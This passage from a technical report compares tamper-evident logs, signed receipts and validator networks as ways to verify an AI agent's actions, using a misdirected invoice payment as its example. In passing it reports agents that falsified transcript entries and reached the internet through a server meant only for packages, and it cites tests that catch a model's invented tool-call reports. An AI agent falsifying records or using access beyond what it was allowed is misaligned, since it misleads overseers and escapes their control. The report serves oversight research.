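The log now has eight records and the root *R*. The operator sends *L₇*, *L₈*, *C* and *E*. The firm computes H(*E*, H(*C*, *L₇*)) and compares it with the *R₇* it stored. It then computes H(*E*, H(*C*, H(*L₇*, *L₈*))) and compares it with *R*. If both match, the first seven records are the same in both versions. If the operator has changed payment 7 in the meantime, it can't find four digests that make both comparisons match.

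Laurie and colleagues give an upper limit of ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 1 hashes for a log of *n* entries. For 1,048,576 entries, that is 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

These proofs help only if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach treat the log's keeper as completely untrusted but assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible. They also require whoever submits an event to pass the log's new signed state to the auditors immediately, because otherwise the submitter could later help the keeper roll back the log. In the invoice case, the operator's own software submits the records, so an outside party has to obtain the signed states.

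### Split views and witnesses

An operator using Merkle trees can still present a split view by keeping two trees with different records of payment 7 and giving the firm one root and an auditor the other. All inclusion and consistency proofs will pass for both the firm and the auditor. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this problem and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

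The firm and the auditor could find the deception by comparing roots. Engineers call the regular exchange of roots among readers gossip, and it works only after the fact and only if the two readers are in contact. Witnesses can prevent the split view instead, by co-signing the state of the log before any reader relies on it:

1. The operator sends each witness the new size and root of the log, with a consistency proof from the last state that this witness signed.
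2. The witness checks the proof. If it passes, the witness signs the new state and stores it.
3. The firm accepts a root only if enough of the witnesses it has chosen have signed it.

*tlog cosignature*, a specification for these signatures, calls the required number a quorum. Sigsum, a transparency log project, includes a form of co-signing in its log design, so readers do not have to rely on gossip afterwards.

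The size of the quorum determines how many dishonest witnesses the scheme can tolerate. If there are *n* witnesses and readers require *q* signatures, two conflicting versions need 2*q* signatures in total, so at least 2*q* − *n* witnesses must have signed both, which an honest witness never does. With five witnesses, the operator would need three dishonest ones if the quorum is four, and one if it is three. If the quorum is two, it needs none, because it can show one tree to two honest witnesses and the other tree to two more. However, a large quorum makes the log more vulnerable to outages. If readers require four signatures out of five, two offline witnesses can halt the log.

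The calculation also assumes that the firm and the auditor rely on the same five witnesses. If they chose entirely different ones, the operator could again keep two trees without any witness noticing.

If enough witnesses collude with the operator, the split view succeeds and every signature is still valid. Two signed states with the same size and different roots would prove the fraud to anyone, but somebody would have to obtain both. Five witnesses with one owner amount to a single witness, and if that owner is the operator, the firm is relying on the operator's word again. The firm therefore needs to know who runs each witness, which it can't establish through cryptography.

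### From web certificates to SCITT

Many of these techniques became established through Certificate Transparency, a system for logging the certificates that identify websites. A browser checks that it has reached a bank's real website by looking for a certificate for the bank's name, signed by a company called a certificate authority. If an authority mistakenly issues that certificate to a fraudster, the fraudster can impersonate the bank. Certificate Transparency puts certificates into public logs, where the bank can look for any it didn't request. Laurie and colleagues stress that the logs only let the people concerned notice a wrong certificate and don't prevent an authority from issuing one. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the main standards body for the internet, published their version 2.0 as an experimental specification in December 2021.

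The firm has a strong reason to watch for payments from its own account, just as the bank has a strong reason to watch for certificates in its own name. But Certificate Transparency was designed for browsers to refuse certificates that are not in a log, which gives certificate authorities a strong reason to log them. An agent's operator usually lacks this incentive, because the firm's bank will normally carry out payment 7 whether or not the operator has logged it.

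Birkholz and colleagues describe SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), a more general design that the IETF has since published. An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. The service verifies the signature, checks the statement against its published rules, adds it to its log, and returns a receipt. The receipt contains a signed inclusion proof, which anyone can check offline to confirm that the statement is in the log. It doesn't show that the bank or any other receiver carried out the action.

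SCITT became a Proposed Standard, the first level of the IETF's standards track, in June 2026. It was written for statements about software, such as lists of components and test results, but is expected to suit other kinds. It requires a log that nobody can rewrite and that shows every reader the same sequence, but lets the service choose the mechanism. A firm that sees the SCITT name on a product therefore still has to ask who the witnesses are, or what the service uses in their place.

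Toraman's draft, dated 15 August 2026, applies SCITT to records of agents' actions. It is one person's proposal, not an IETF standard. Toraman reports that his software doesn't yet produce all the fields that registration requires. He also warns that registration alone doesn't protect against a split view when someone checks a record offline.

### Write-once storage and outside timestamps

Two older and simpler measures give part of the same protection. Write-once storage is a device or service that prevents anyone from overwriting or deleting data, so an administrator couldn't change the record of payment 7 in place. But this protection depends on the device working correctly, as Crosby and Wallach note, and a distant verifier can't check that from a copy of the log. An operator that owns the device can also fill a second one with different records and present that instead. If an outside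 company runs the storage, the operator can't swap it as easily, but the firm then has to trust that company.

A timestamp authority signs a digest together with the current time. Stone recommends this for agent logs because their times otherwise come from the operator's own clock. If the operator has the final digest stamped at 18:00 every day, the firm knows that the log existed in that form by then. An operator that discovers the wrong payment the next morning can't produce a new version of the log with the old stamp.

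The stamp doesn't show that this log was the only version. The operator could prepare two logs before 18:00, have both stamped, and decide later which one to present. An ordinary timestamp authority would sign both because, unlike a witness, it doesn't check whether a new digest is consistent with an earlier one.

### Payment 7 in a tamper-evident log

The table applies the six tests to a hash chain that only the operator holds, and to a Merkle log that independent witnesses co-sign.

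| Failure | Chain held by the operator alone | Log with independent witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Later alteration | Undetected if the operator recomputes the chain | Detectable once the witnesses have signed a state that includes the record |
| Missing record | Undetected | Detectable if the operator removes the record after that point, but not if it never wrote one |
| False capture | Undetected | Undetected |
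| Split view | Undetected unless readers compare copies | Prevented unless enough witnesses collude |
| Substitution | Undetected | Undetected |
| Faithful record of a wrong act | The record remains only if the operator leaves it alone | The record remains provable, but somebody still has to judge the payment |

None of these methods detects false capture. If the operator's software writes an approved supplier's account number at 10:10 while the money goes to a stranger, the chain will link the false record correctly, the inclusion proof will pass, and five honest witnesses will sign. Hash-chaining OpenAI's transcripts would have preserved the agents' falsified entries along with the true ones. In the email that Travis H. quotes, Kelsey also says that his own method works only if the logging machine is honest when it writes the log.

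When the bank statement arrives showing account 9042, the witnesses do prevent the operator from replacing its false record with a correct one and claiming that the log was right all along.

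## Signed receipts and who signs them

A receipt is a signed statement about one action. If someone other than the operator signs it, it can protect against false capture, which tamper-evident logs can't detect. Most proposals for agent receipts have similar fields, so they differ mainly in who holds the signing key.

### The fields of a receipt

A full receipt for payment 7 might look like this, with invented and shortened digests:

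| Field | Payment 7 |
|---|---|
| Who acted | The operator's invoice agent, working for the firm |
| What it called | The bank's payment service |
| Hash of the input | 7be2, the digest of the request to pay $4,800 to account 9042 |
| Hash of the output | c05a, the digest of the bank's reply that it made the payment |
| Time | 10:10:04 |
| Rule applied | 19fd, the digest of the payment rules and the supplier list; result "allow" |
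| Signature | The signer's signature over all the fields above |

The digests keep the receipt short and the firm's data private, but they hide the account number. If the operator later produces a request with account 5518, the firm can hash it and see that the result isn't 7be2. The firm needs the original request or its bank statement to learn that the money went to account 9042.

Existing formats leave out some of these fields. A receipt in *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) includes an identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes, the time and a signature, but not the agent's name or the rule. The format in *Epistemic Guard* (2026) records separately whether the tool ran and whether it succeeded, which is useful when a payment tool runs but the bank rejects the payment.

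The rule is especially useful for payment 7, because the operator might add account 9042 to the supplier list that evening. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) gives an exact method for computing the policy digest. The signer hashes each policy file, lists the file names and hashes in a fixed order, and hashes the list. If the supplier list is one of the files, adding an account changes the digest, so the evening's version no longer matches the receipt. This helps only if the operator can't also replace the receipt.

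### The agent's own software

In the simplest arrangement, the runtime, which is the program that runs the agent, holds the signing key. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) uses this arrangement to catch false reports by the language model. When the model requests a tool call, the runtime makes it and signs a receipt with the key, which the model can't read. The system then checks what the model tells the user against the receipts. If the invoice agent claims to have paid an approved supplier but the bank's reply names account 9042, the system can flag the claim.

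Basu tested this on 1,800 artificial cases, of which 1,200 contained a planted error such as an invented tool call or a wrong count. Basu reports that it detected 91% of the errors, raised false alarms in 4% of the clean cases, and added about 12 milliseconds of delay. But the detection rates for the six kinds of error average about 87%, and each kind has the same number of cases, so the 91% looks slightly too high. Basu acknowledges that real errors may also be harder to spot than planted ones.

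These receipts don't protect against the operator, which controls the runtime and can forge a receipt or refuse to issue one. They are also useless as evidence for outsiders, because Basu's signature is an authentication code computed with a secret key, and checking it requires the same key. If the operator gave the firm that key, the firm could forge receipts too, and a court couldn't tell which of them had made a given receipt.

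*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) removes the outside operator by running the agent on its owner's hardware. A small trusted program called PunkGo checks what each agent is allowed to do and records its actions in a Merkle log, at about 400 actions a second. To use it, the firm would have to bring the invoice agent in-house.

This would protect the firm's records from its agent, but the bank and other outsiders would still have to trust the firm. Zhang concedes that a user with full administrator rights can stop the program, edit the stored records and rebuild the log. The agent also carries out actions outside the machine itself and then reports the results, so it could pay account 9042 and report paying 5518. In one of Zhang's tests, PunkGo blocked five forbidden actions and logged none of them, so a firm using it might never learn that its agent had tried to break a rule.

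### A gateway run by the operator

A gateway is a separate program that the agent's calls have to pass through. It checks each call against the rules, signs a receipt and either forwards the call or blocks it. The agent can't forge a receipt without breaking into the gateway, but the operator can forge or withhold one because it runs the gateway and holds the signing key.

Gupta places the signer in such a program and claims that an agent cannot perform an undetected operation, because every valid tool call passes through that program. This is true only if the agent has no other way to reach outside systems. In July, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a server that was only supposed to supply software packages.

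Gupta reports that signed receipts allowed full reconstruction of the sequence of actions in 85% of test episodes. This figure deserves some caution because the paper's results on detection time are inconsistent. Gupta claims a 12.4% cut compared with ordinary log monitoring, but the paper's table shows a fall from 21.8 to 11.9 seconds, or about 45%.

### What three IETF drafts say they don't prove

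Three authors each submitted or revised a proposal for agent receipts at the IETF in August 2026. All three proposals are individual drafts, not standards. Anyone can submit an individual draft, and it expires after six months unless its author renews it. A product that "follows an IETF draft" on receipts may therefore be following one person's proposal.

The drafts state their limits openly. Farley's main receipt records an access decision, and he warns that "allow" means only that the gateway permitted the call. The firm would have the same receipt for payment 7 even if the bank had then rejected it. To show that the payment went through, the firm needs a second receipt, issued after the bank replies.

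Farley also defines a spending receipt that records the amount, the currency, an optional category and the decision. The receipt omits the agent's identity and the organisation's name by design, and its listed fields do not include the payee. For payment 7, it would correctly show that the gateway allowed $4,800 but would not reveal the problem.

The receipts in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) do record whether the action succeeded. The draft warns that whoever controls the signing key can produce a valid history of events that never happened. Sahu's signer runs beside the agent, so the operator could do this. Sahu also concedes that the timestamps come only from the signer's clock and that someone can remove receipts from the end of the chain undetected. A witness would solve the last problem, but Sahu doesn't require one because some users work on machines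 without a network connection.

Toraman is more concerned that people might infer too much from a valid receipt. His draft states that a receipt doesn't show that the agent was right, that its inputs were true, that a named person approved the exact action beforehand, or that the action had its intended effect. His companion draft for payments lets a verifier compare the claimed effect with a public ledger. An ordinary bank transfer doesn't appear on a public ledger, so the firm would have to check it against its bank statement.

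None of the three formats would stop a dishonest operator from signing a false receipt for payment 7. They do make the receipt harder to deny or alter afterwards, which helps when the operator is honest but its agent or one of its employees is not.

### An independent third party

A company that the operator doesn't control could run the gateway instead. The operator then couldn't forge a receipt without that company's help. But the company could forge receipts or refuse to issue them, and it might see the firm's payments. The operator could also bypass the gateway by calling the bank directly, unless the bank accepted only calls that came through the gateway.

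Third-party signing seems to be rare. Figuera reports that it is planned for Pipelock, a gateway product, but only the operator-run version has shipped. Keita and Homan propose an independent signing service, but mainly for research experiments.

### The receiver: Sello

The bank is independent of the operator and sees every payment request directly, so Figuera's protocol, Sello, has the bank sign the receipt and publish it in a log. To keep the firm's payments private, the bank must encrypt the receipt with the firm's public encryption key. It shouldn't rely on the agent for this key, because a compromised agent could supply a different one and leave the firm with receipts it can't read.

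Sello solves this with the authorisation token, the credential an agent presents to show that it may act for someone. The token contains the firm's public encryption key, and the token's issuer signs the whole token, so nobody can swap the key without invalidating the signature. For payment 7, the bank does the following:

1. It checks the issuer's signature on the token and takes the firm's key from it.
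2. It makes the payment, or refuses to.
3. It writes a receipt with an identifier for the agent, the type of action, the hashes of the request and the reply, the result and the time.
4. It encrypts the receipt with the firm's key and signs the encrypted version with its own.
5. It sends the result to a public transparency log, which returns a proof that the receipt is included.

The bank also attaches an unencrypted header containing a hash of the token, which the firm uses to find the receipt later:

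1. The firm hashes its copy of the token and asks each log it trusts for receipts with that hash.
2. It checks that the log named in each receipt is the one that returned it, and verifies the inclusion proof against a root signed by witnesses.
3. It looks up the bank's public key in a registry and checks the bank's signature.
4. It decrypts the receipt with its private key and reads it.

The firm rejects the receipt if any check fails. The operator can't forge a receipt because it doesn't have the bank's signing key, but the bank can forge one or refuse to issue one.

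Whoever runs the key registry could also list a false key for the bank and then sign receipts in its name. The token's issuer could give the agent a second token containing someone else's encryption key. If the bank accepted that token, the receipt for payment 7 would have a hash that the firm never searches for. The operator should therefore not control the registry or issue the tokens.

Sello also limits the damage if a thief steals the bank's signing key. Once the bank reports the theft, the firm rejects any receipt signed with that key that entered the log at or after the reported time. The firm uses the log's time because a thief could write any time into the receipt. Forged receipts that entered the log between the theft and the report will still pass.

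### What Sello costs and where it fails

A complete receipt takes up 467 bytes. In Figuera's test on a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took about 0.28 milliseconds. At these speeds, computing power is no obstacle for a bank. But the test used a mock log inside the same program, so the times don't include sending the receipt over a network.

Figuera suggests that a service can reply to the agent first and publish the receipt in the background. This keeps payments fast, but if the bank's system fails between those two steps, the bank will have made payment 7 without publishing a receipt.

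The protocol has several other weaknesses, most of which Figuera states openly:

- Collusion. If the bank helps the operator by signing a false receipt, Sello can't detect it.
- Replay. The bank could sign the same event twice. The firm is supposed to treat receipts as one event if they match in every important field and in the time to the second. The bank sets the time, though, so a copy dated a minute later would look like a new payment. Two genuine, identical payments within one second would count as one.
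- Leaked metadata. Anyone reading the log can see which service signed a receipt and which receipts belong to the same token. An observer couldn't read the amounts but could count the firm's 12 payments.
- Lost keys. If the firm loses its private key, it can never read its old receipts again.
- Incomplete answers. A log may return only some of the matching receipts, and the first version of Sello has no way to prove that the set is complete.

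The receipt also contains only hashes of the request and the reply, so the firm can't read the account number from it unless the bank adds the number in an optional field. Banks that adopt Sello should probably include the number in receipts for payments. No service had adopted Sello when Figuera published the design in May 2026.

### Two signatures on one receipt

A receipt can also require two signatures. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes AgentBound, a system in which the agent signs a description of the proposed action and of the rules that apply to it. A separate governance service then countersigns the description, the agent's signature and the decision. The agent and the service must both sign to complete a receipt, so either can prevent one by refusing.

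The second signature adds little if the operator holds both keys. AgentBound creates its receipt before the action takes place, so the receipt can't show what the bank did. Kaul and colleagues describe a benchmark for the system but have not yet published results.

Signatures from both the agent and the bank would be more informative than the bank's alone. With Sello, a dishonest bank that had seen the agent's token could invent a request to pay account 9042 and sign a receipt for it. If the agent had to sign each request, the bank couldn't do this, and the operator couldn't blame the bank for changing the account number.

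An open-source project called Signet comes close to this arrangement. According to Figuera, the server that provides the tool has signed its responses with its own key since version 0.4. But his comparison of receipt systems lists Signet as lacking receiver-side signing and doesn't explain why. Sello may therefore be less unusual in this respect than the comparison suggests.

### Adoption and signed payment mandates

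Large AI companies already sign some of their models' output, but for a different purpose. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how Anthropic signs the reasoning text of its Claude models so that its servers can recognise the text when a customer sends it back. Google does something similar for Gemini 3, and its signatures also cover requests to call tools. Only the provider can verify these signatures. If the firm could verify them too, it would have good evidence of which model asked for payment 7.

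Farley lists eleven implementations connected with his format. Eight come from his organisation or its sister project. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is the most prominent of the others, but it only reads and validates receipts that other software has signed. Amazon's contribution evaluates policies and doesn't produce receipts. The list shows that some large companies are interested, but it includes no bank or other major receiver that issues receipts.

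Payment companies have put more effort into signed mandates. Before a payment, the principal signs a mandate that specifies what the agent may buy or how much it may spend. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which is based on these mandates, with Mastercard, American Express and PayPal among its partners.

Suppose the firm had signed a mandate containing its supplier list and $5,000 limit. A bank that checked the mandate could have refused payment 7, and in a dispute the firm could prove what its rules were that day. But a mandate records only what the agent was allowed to do, so the firm would still need a receipt or a bank statement to show what the agent did.

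### Why a bank would issue receipts

Figuera admits that no service has a reason to issue Sello receipts in 2026, and suggests three things that could change this.

The first is regulation, for which he points to the logging duties in the EU AI Act. This seems optimistic, because those duties fall on companies that provide or use a high-risk AI system, and a bank that receives a call from somebody else's agent normally does neither. A law would have to place a new duty on receivers.

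Payment protocols could also pay a service only if it issues a receipt. This is more plausible because the service would have an immediate financial reason to comply. But it would work only for paid services, and many of the agent's other 28 calls, such as looking up a supplier, involve no payment.

Finally, customers might pay more for services that issue receipts. They would first have to care about receipts, and few have ever seen one. A large client could get receipts sooner by making them a condition of its contract with the bank.

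A bank also has its own reasons for and against signing receipts. A receipt could help it answer a client who claims that it sent money to the wrong account, especially if the agent had signed the request. But if the bank made the mistake, the receipt would be evidence against it. The bank would also have to protect another signing key and deal with customers' questions about receipts, while most of the benefit would go to the firm. Since it already provides statements, it may reasonably decide that those are enough. Receipts would be more valuable to customers of a service that provides no such record, but that service may have even less reason to pay for them.

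### Payment 7 with a signed receipt

The table compares a receipt signed by the operator's gateway with one that the bank signs and publishes through Sello.

| Failure | Signed by the operator's gateway | Signed and published by the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Later alteration | The operator can sign a new version, unless an outsider holds the old one | The operator can't alter it, and the log preserves the bank's first version |
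| Missing record | The operator can omit it | The operator can't delete it, but the bank may not issue it or the log may not return it |
| False capture | Undetected | Prevented for the request and the reply if the bank is honest |
| Split view | Possible | Prevented unless enough of the log's witnesses collude |
| Substitution | Undetected | Undetected |
| Faithful record of a wrong act | May show which rule the gateway applied | Shows that the bank made the payment, but not why the agent asked for it |

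The bank's receipt is better evidence of the transfer, but it identifies the agent only by its token. If one of the operator's employees copied the token and made payment 7 by hand, the bank would issue the same receipt.

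## Networks of validators that check and vote

The bank's receipt for payment 7 can't show whether the promised agent asked for the transfer. A validator network tries to settle such questions by having several outsiders, called validators, examine a claim about the agent and vote on it. Validators usually earn a fee and put down a deposit that they can lose if they cheat. Most of these networks keep their votes and deposits on a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many computers, so that no single company can change a result afterwards.

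### Re-running, judging and reporting facts

Validators may run the agent's computation again, judge whether its result was right, or vote on a fact about the outside world. For payment 7, these jobs answer different questions:

| Job | Question | What the validators need |
|---|---|---|
| Run the computation again | Does the promised model, given the same prompt and invoice, ask to pay account 9042? | The model's weights and settings, and the full prompt |
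| Judge the result | Should the agent have paid this invoice? | The firm's rules, its supplier list and the invoice |
| Vote on an outside fact | Did $4,800 reach account 9042? | Evidence from the bank |

If a computation is repeatable, every honest validator that re-runs it should get the same correct result. But the developers of most leading commercial models keep the weights secret, so outsiders can re-run only open-weight models.

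A judgement may have no single right answer. Honest validators would agree that account 9042 isn't on the firm's list, but they could disagree about whether the agent should have recognised a forged invoice.

A program on a blockchain can't look into a bank account, so validators vote on outside facts of this kind. Engineers call a system that supplies such facts an oracle. The votes are only as reliable as the validators' evidence, and the firm's bank statement is private. If the operator provides the statement, it could give the validators a forgery.

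### Committees and thresholds

It would be expensive for every member of a large network to check every action, so many networks draw a random committee. Suppose 30% of the members are dishonest, and the network draws 21 members to decide by simple majority whether payment 7 was proper. If *X* is the number of dishonest members on the committee, the chance that they have a majority is

P(*X* ≥ 11) = Σ C(21, *k*) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7²¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 2.6%,

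where the sum runs from *k* = 11 to 21 and C(21, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of 21. About one committee in 38 could therefore approve a false claim.

Many networks require two-thirds of the votes instead. With a threshold of 14 votes, the chance that dishonest members can approve a false claim falls to about 0.06%. But eight dishonest members can block a true claim by withholding their votes, and the chance of drawing at least eight is about 28%. The better threshold depends on which mistake is worse. If the bank waits for the committee's approval before it pays, blocking a true claim delays payment of an invoice, while approving a false one could cause a $4,800 loss.

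The two-thirds rule also helps when members vote over an unreliable connection and nobody can tell a member who refuses to vote from one whose message is late. Suppose at most six of the 21 members are dishonest. The 15 honest members can reach the required 14 votes even if the other six stay silent, so the network can't be stuck for long. As with a log's witnesses, two conflicting decisions would need at least seven members to vote for both, and at most six would do so. If the threshold were 11 votes, one member voting for both could be enough to let conflicting decisions pass.

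These calculations hold only if an attacker can't predict or influence the draw and each member is a separate party. On an open network, one person can register hundreds of accounts (a Sybil attack). Many networks therefore weight votes by deposit size, in which case the 30% is the dishonest share of the deposited money.

### When every validator uses the same AI judge

The figure of 2.6% also holds only if the honest members vote correctly. If they judge invoices for a few cents each, most will probably leave the work to a language model.

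Suppose all 21 members are honest, but each relies on an AI judge that accepts 30% of well-forged invoices. If the judges' errors were independent, a majority would accept a forged invoice 2.6% of the time, as before. If all 21 use the same model with the same instructions, they will mostly be right or wrong together, so the committee will accept about 30% of the forgeries, almost the same as a single member would.

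A fraudster with access to the same model can do better than 30% by trying different versions of the invoice until one passes and sending that one to the firm.

Requiring validators to use different models would help, although models trained on similar data may still make similar mistakes. If the network pays validators for agreeing with the majority, they also have a reason to choose the same model as everyone else.

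### Deposits and slashing

A network can also demand a deposit from the operator and take it away if a check shows that the operator cheated, which is called slashing. How large must the deposit be? Let *p* be the chance that the network checks a given action, *G* the gain from cheating, and *D* the deposit. A cheat who isn't caught keeps *G*, and one who is caught loses *D*, so cheating earns on average

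(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *D*.

If the network checks 5% of actions and the operator stands to gain $4,800 from payment 7, cheating doesn't pay as long as

*D* > *G* × (1 − *p*) / *p* = $4,800 × 0.95 / 0.05 = $91,200.

The deposit must therefore be more than 19 times the payment. This result depends on several assumptions:

- The operator can't tell which actions the network will check. If it can, it will simply cheat on the others.
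- Every check detects cheating. If half the checks miss it, the deposit must exceed $187,200.
- A cheat who is caught has to give up the $4,800. If the money is already out of reach, the deposit must exceed $96,000.
- The operator cheats only once before a check can catch it. If it steals $4,800 through each of its 12 payments before any result comes in, the deposit must exceed about $119,000.
- The operator cares only about the average financial result and faces no other penalty. A company that could lose its clients or end up in court would need a smaller deposit.

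Even a large deposit deters only deliberate cheating, so it wouldn't stop a forged invoice from misleading an honest operator's agent. And the firm recovers its $4,800 only if the network's rules give the slashed money to the victim.

### Why validators skip the work

Validators put down deposits too, but these may not be enough to make them check the work. *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer* (Luu et al., 2015) calls this problem the verifier's dilemma, because checking costs money and a validator who skips it usually collects the same reward.

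Suppose a re-run costs $0.10, the validator's deposit is $100, and one result in 10,000 is wrong. A validator who approves everything without checking saves $0.10 per result and loses an average of $0.01 to slashing. If operators are more honest, wrong results are rarer and the average loss is smaller, so validators have even less incentive to check.

Copying the other validators' votes is safer still, because the network often decides who was wrong by comparing each vote with the majority. A common defence is commit-reveal, in which each validator first publishes a digest computed from its vote and a secret random number, and reveals both only after the others have published their digests. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents and blockchains, lists a proposed standard, ERC-8033, that combines commit-reveal with deposits for a council of agents.

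Commit-reveal stops validators from copying a published vote, but they can still approve everything, agree on their votes in private or buy their answers from the same checking service.

The network can also plant wrong results and slash validators who approve them. If it plants one in every 100 results in the example above, a validator who approves without checking loses an average of about $1 per result, or ten times the cost of a re-run. But the planted errors have to look like real errors, which is difficult if the real errors are cleverly forged invoices.

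### Results that stand unless someone challenges them

Some networks avoid most votes by accepting a result unless someone challenges it within a fixed period. The operator puts down a deposit when publishing the result, and a challenger must put one down too.

This arrangement can work with a single honest challenger, whereas a committee needs a majority or two-thirds of its members to be honest. The challenger needs access to the data, enough time to check it before the deadline and enough money for the deposit.

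To keep disputes cheap, the two sides search for the exact step where they disagree. In a forum thread on the Ethereum standard *ERC-8004*, the developers of a service called AgentChain describe how they do this:

1. A worker claims a task, locks up a deposit and returns the result with a digest of the computation's final state.
2. Anyone watching can dispute the result before the challenge period ends.
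3. The two sides repeatedly divide the disputed computation into smaller parts and compare their digests, which leaves a much shorter stretch to examine each time.
4. When only one step is left, the blockchain checks that step. The loser forfeits the deposit, and the winner collects both.

The developers report that a dispute over a computation of 4 billion steps takes 11 rounds. This is consistent with dividing the disputed part by eight each round, since 8¹¹ is about 8.6 billion. Their account doesn't show how the system performs in real disputes.

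For payment 7, the main problem is the delay. If the bank transfers the money immediately, a successful challenge a day later may cost the operator its deposit without bringing the $4,800 back. If the bank waits for the challenge period to end, the firm pays its invoices later.

An unchallenged result may also mean that nobody checked it. Challengers earn money only when they find a mistake, so if the deposits deter fraud, challengers have little reason to keep looking for it. The firm could act as its own challenger, which is probably the most reliable arrangement, but then it has to do the checking it hoped to leave to the network.

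### Why a re-run often gives a different answer

Both re-runs and step-by-step disputes require two honest parties to get the same result from the same computation, but with language models they often get different results.

One reason is deliberate randomness. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random in proportion to these probabilities. The operator can remove this randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely token.

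The output can still vary because computers round the numbers they add, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which its processors add numbers. This changes the results very slightly, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can determine which one the model writes. Every later token depends on that choice, so the rest of the text may differ too.

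In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured this by giving an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

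The lab then rewrote the relevant routines so that the order of additions no longer depended on the number of requests, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. So the problem can be solved, at least when the hardware and software are the same. But the change made generation slower. In a test, a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26 to generate 1,000 answers.

Most differences of this kind wouldn't affect payment 7, because the model could word its reasoning differently and still request the same transfer. A validator should compare the requested amount and account as well as the text. But if the model was about as likely to reject the invoice as to pay it, an honest re-run could give the opposite result, and slashing the operator for that would be unfair.

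### Checks that tolerate small differences

A validator can check whether the output is close enough to what the promised model would have produced, without requiring identical text. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) does this using the model's internal values. The operator saves a compact fingerprint of the largest values in the model's last layer. The validator then runs the prompt and the finished answer through the same model and checks whether its own values match the fingerprint within a set tolerance. This is much faster than generating the answer again, because a model can process a finished text in parallel.

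The fingerprint takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full values. In the paper's tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. But an operator could generate the answer with a cheaper model, then run the promised model over it once to compute a valid fingerprint.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by checking the tokens themselves. The operator and the validator use the same random seed, the starting number for the software's random choices, so both should pick nearly the same tokens. The validator measures how far each of the operator's tokens is from its own prediction. Rounding causes occasional small deviations, while a different model causes larger or more frequent ones. With 300 output tokens, the test almost perfectly separated correct runs from runs with a compressed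 version of the model. A payment request may be shorter than that, so the validator would probably also need the agent's reasoning or several of its calls.

A validator can also check just a small part of the computation. The Arbitrum Foundation's *The agent economy has a verification problem* describes a method from Offchain Labs, which developed the Arbitrum blockchain. The operator commits to digests of the model's weights and of the internal values from one answer. The client then picks a random point near the output and traces a path back through the network, checking at each step that the value follows from the ones before it. The article reports that, across millions of paths, none of the attacks the researchers tried produced a forgery that passed.

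Checking one path takes milliseconds, but it detects cheating only with some probability, so the method also needs a penalty large enough to deter the operator. The Arbitrum Foundation promotes a blockchain that settles disputes in a similar way, so it has an interest in presenting the approach favourably.

A check that tolerates rounding differences always leaves the operator some freedom. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the operator can choose the one it prefers, and the result will look like ordinary rounding. This would rarely be enough to redirect a payment, but it makes passing the check strong evidence, rather than proof, that the operator ran the promised model.

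### What happens outside the model

A successful re-run shows that the promised model would produce a certain output from a certain prompt, but not what happened before or after that.

The operator could give the validators a different prompt from the one it used. Or, if the model requested a payment to account 5518, the operator could change the account to 9042 before sending the request to the bank. The validators' re-run would produce 5518, which matches the operator's record, so the check would pass. To detect the change, a validator would have to compare the model's request with the bank's receipt or statement.

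Validators also can't repeat most of the agent's tool calls. They can't pay the invoice again, and a supplier's web page may have changed since the agent read it. They have to feed the model the recorded results instead. If those results are false, like some in OpenAI's transcripts, the re-run will use the same false results.

The validators re-run only the model calls that the operator submits. If an employee made payment 7 by hand, there may be no model call to re-run, and the validators won't learn about the payment unless someone else reports it.

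### The vote on a Ukrainian minerals deal

Validators who vote on outside facts can get an answer wrong even when the evidence is public. In March 2025, users of Polymarket, a website for betting on future events, had wagered about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the Trump administration before April. Polymarket leaves disputed outcomes to an oracle called UMA. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit. If the dispute continues, holders of UMA's token vote, and those who have staked more tokens have more influence.

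The vote settled the question as "Yes", although the two countries did not sign an agreement until 30 April, after the vote. Cointelegraph reported an allegation that one large holder had cast 5 million tokens from three accounts, about 25% of the votes, to profit from the result. Polymarket acknowledged that the outcome contradicted users' expectations and its own clarification of the question, but refused to refund the losing bets.

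It isn't clear that this was an attack. A quarter of the votes is not a majority, so other holders must also have voted "Yes". Some Polymarket users blamed carelessness by the large holders who regularly decide UMA's disputes. UMA takes a small part of the stake of voters who end up in the minority, which in this case would have been those who voted "No". A voter who expects the others to choose the wrong answer therefore has a financial reason to choose it too.

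Either explanation should worry the firm. If it asked a similar network whether the operator had made an improper payment, the operator or its friends could buy votes. Honest voters would also have less evidence than voters had about the minerals deal, which newspapers around the world covered.

### Fake reviewers in the ERC-8004 registries

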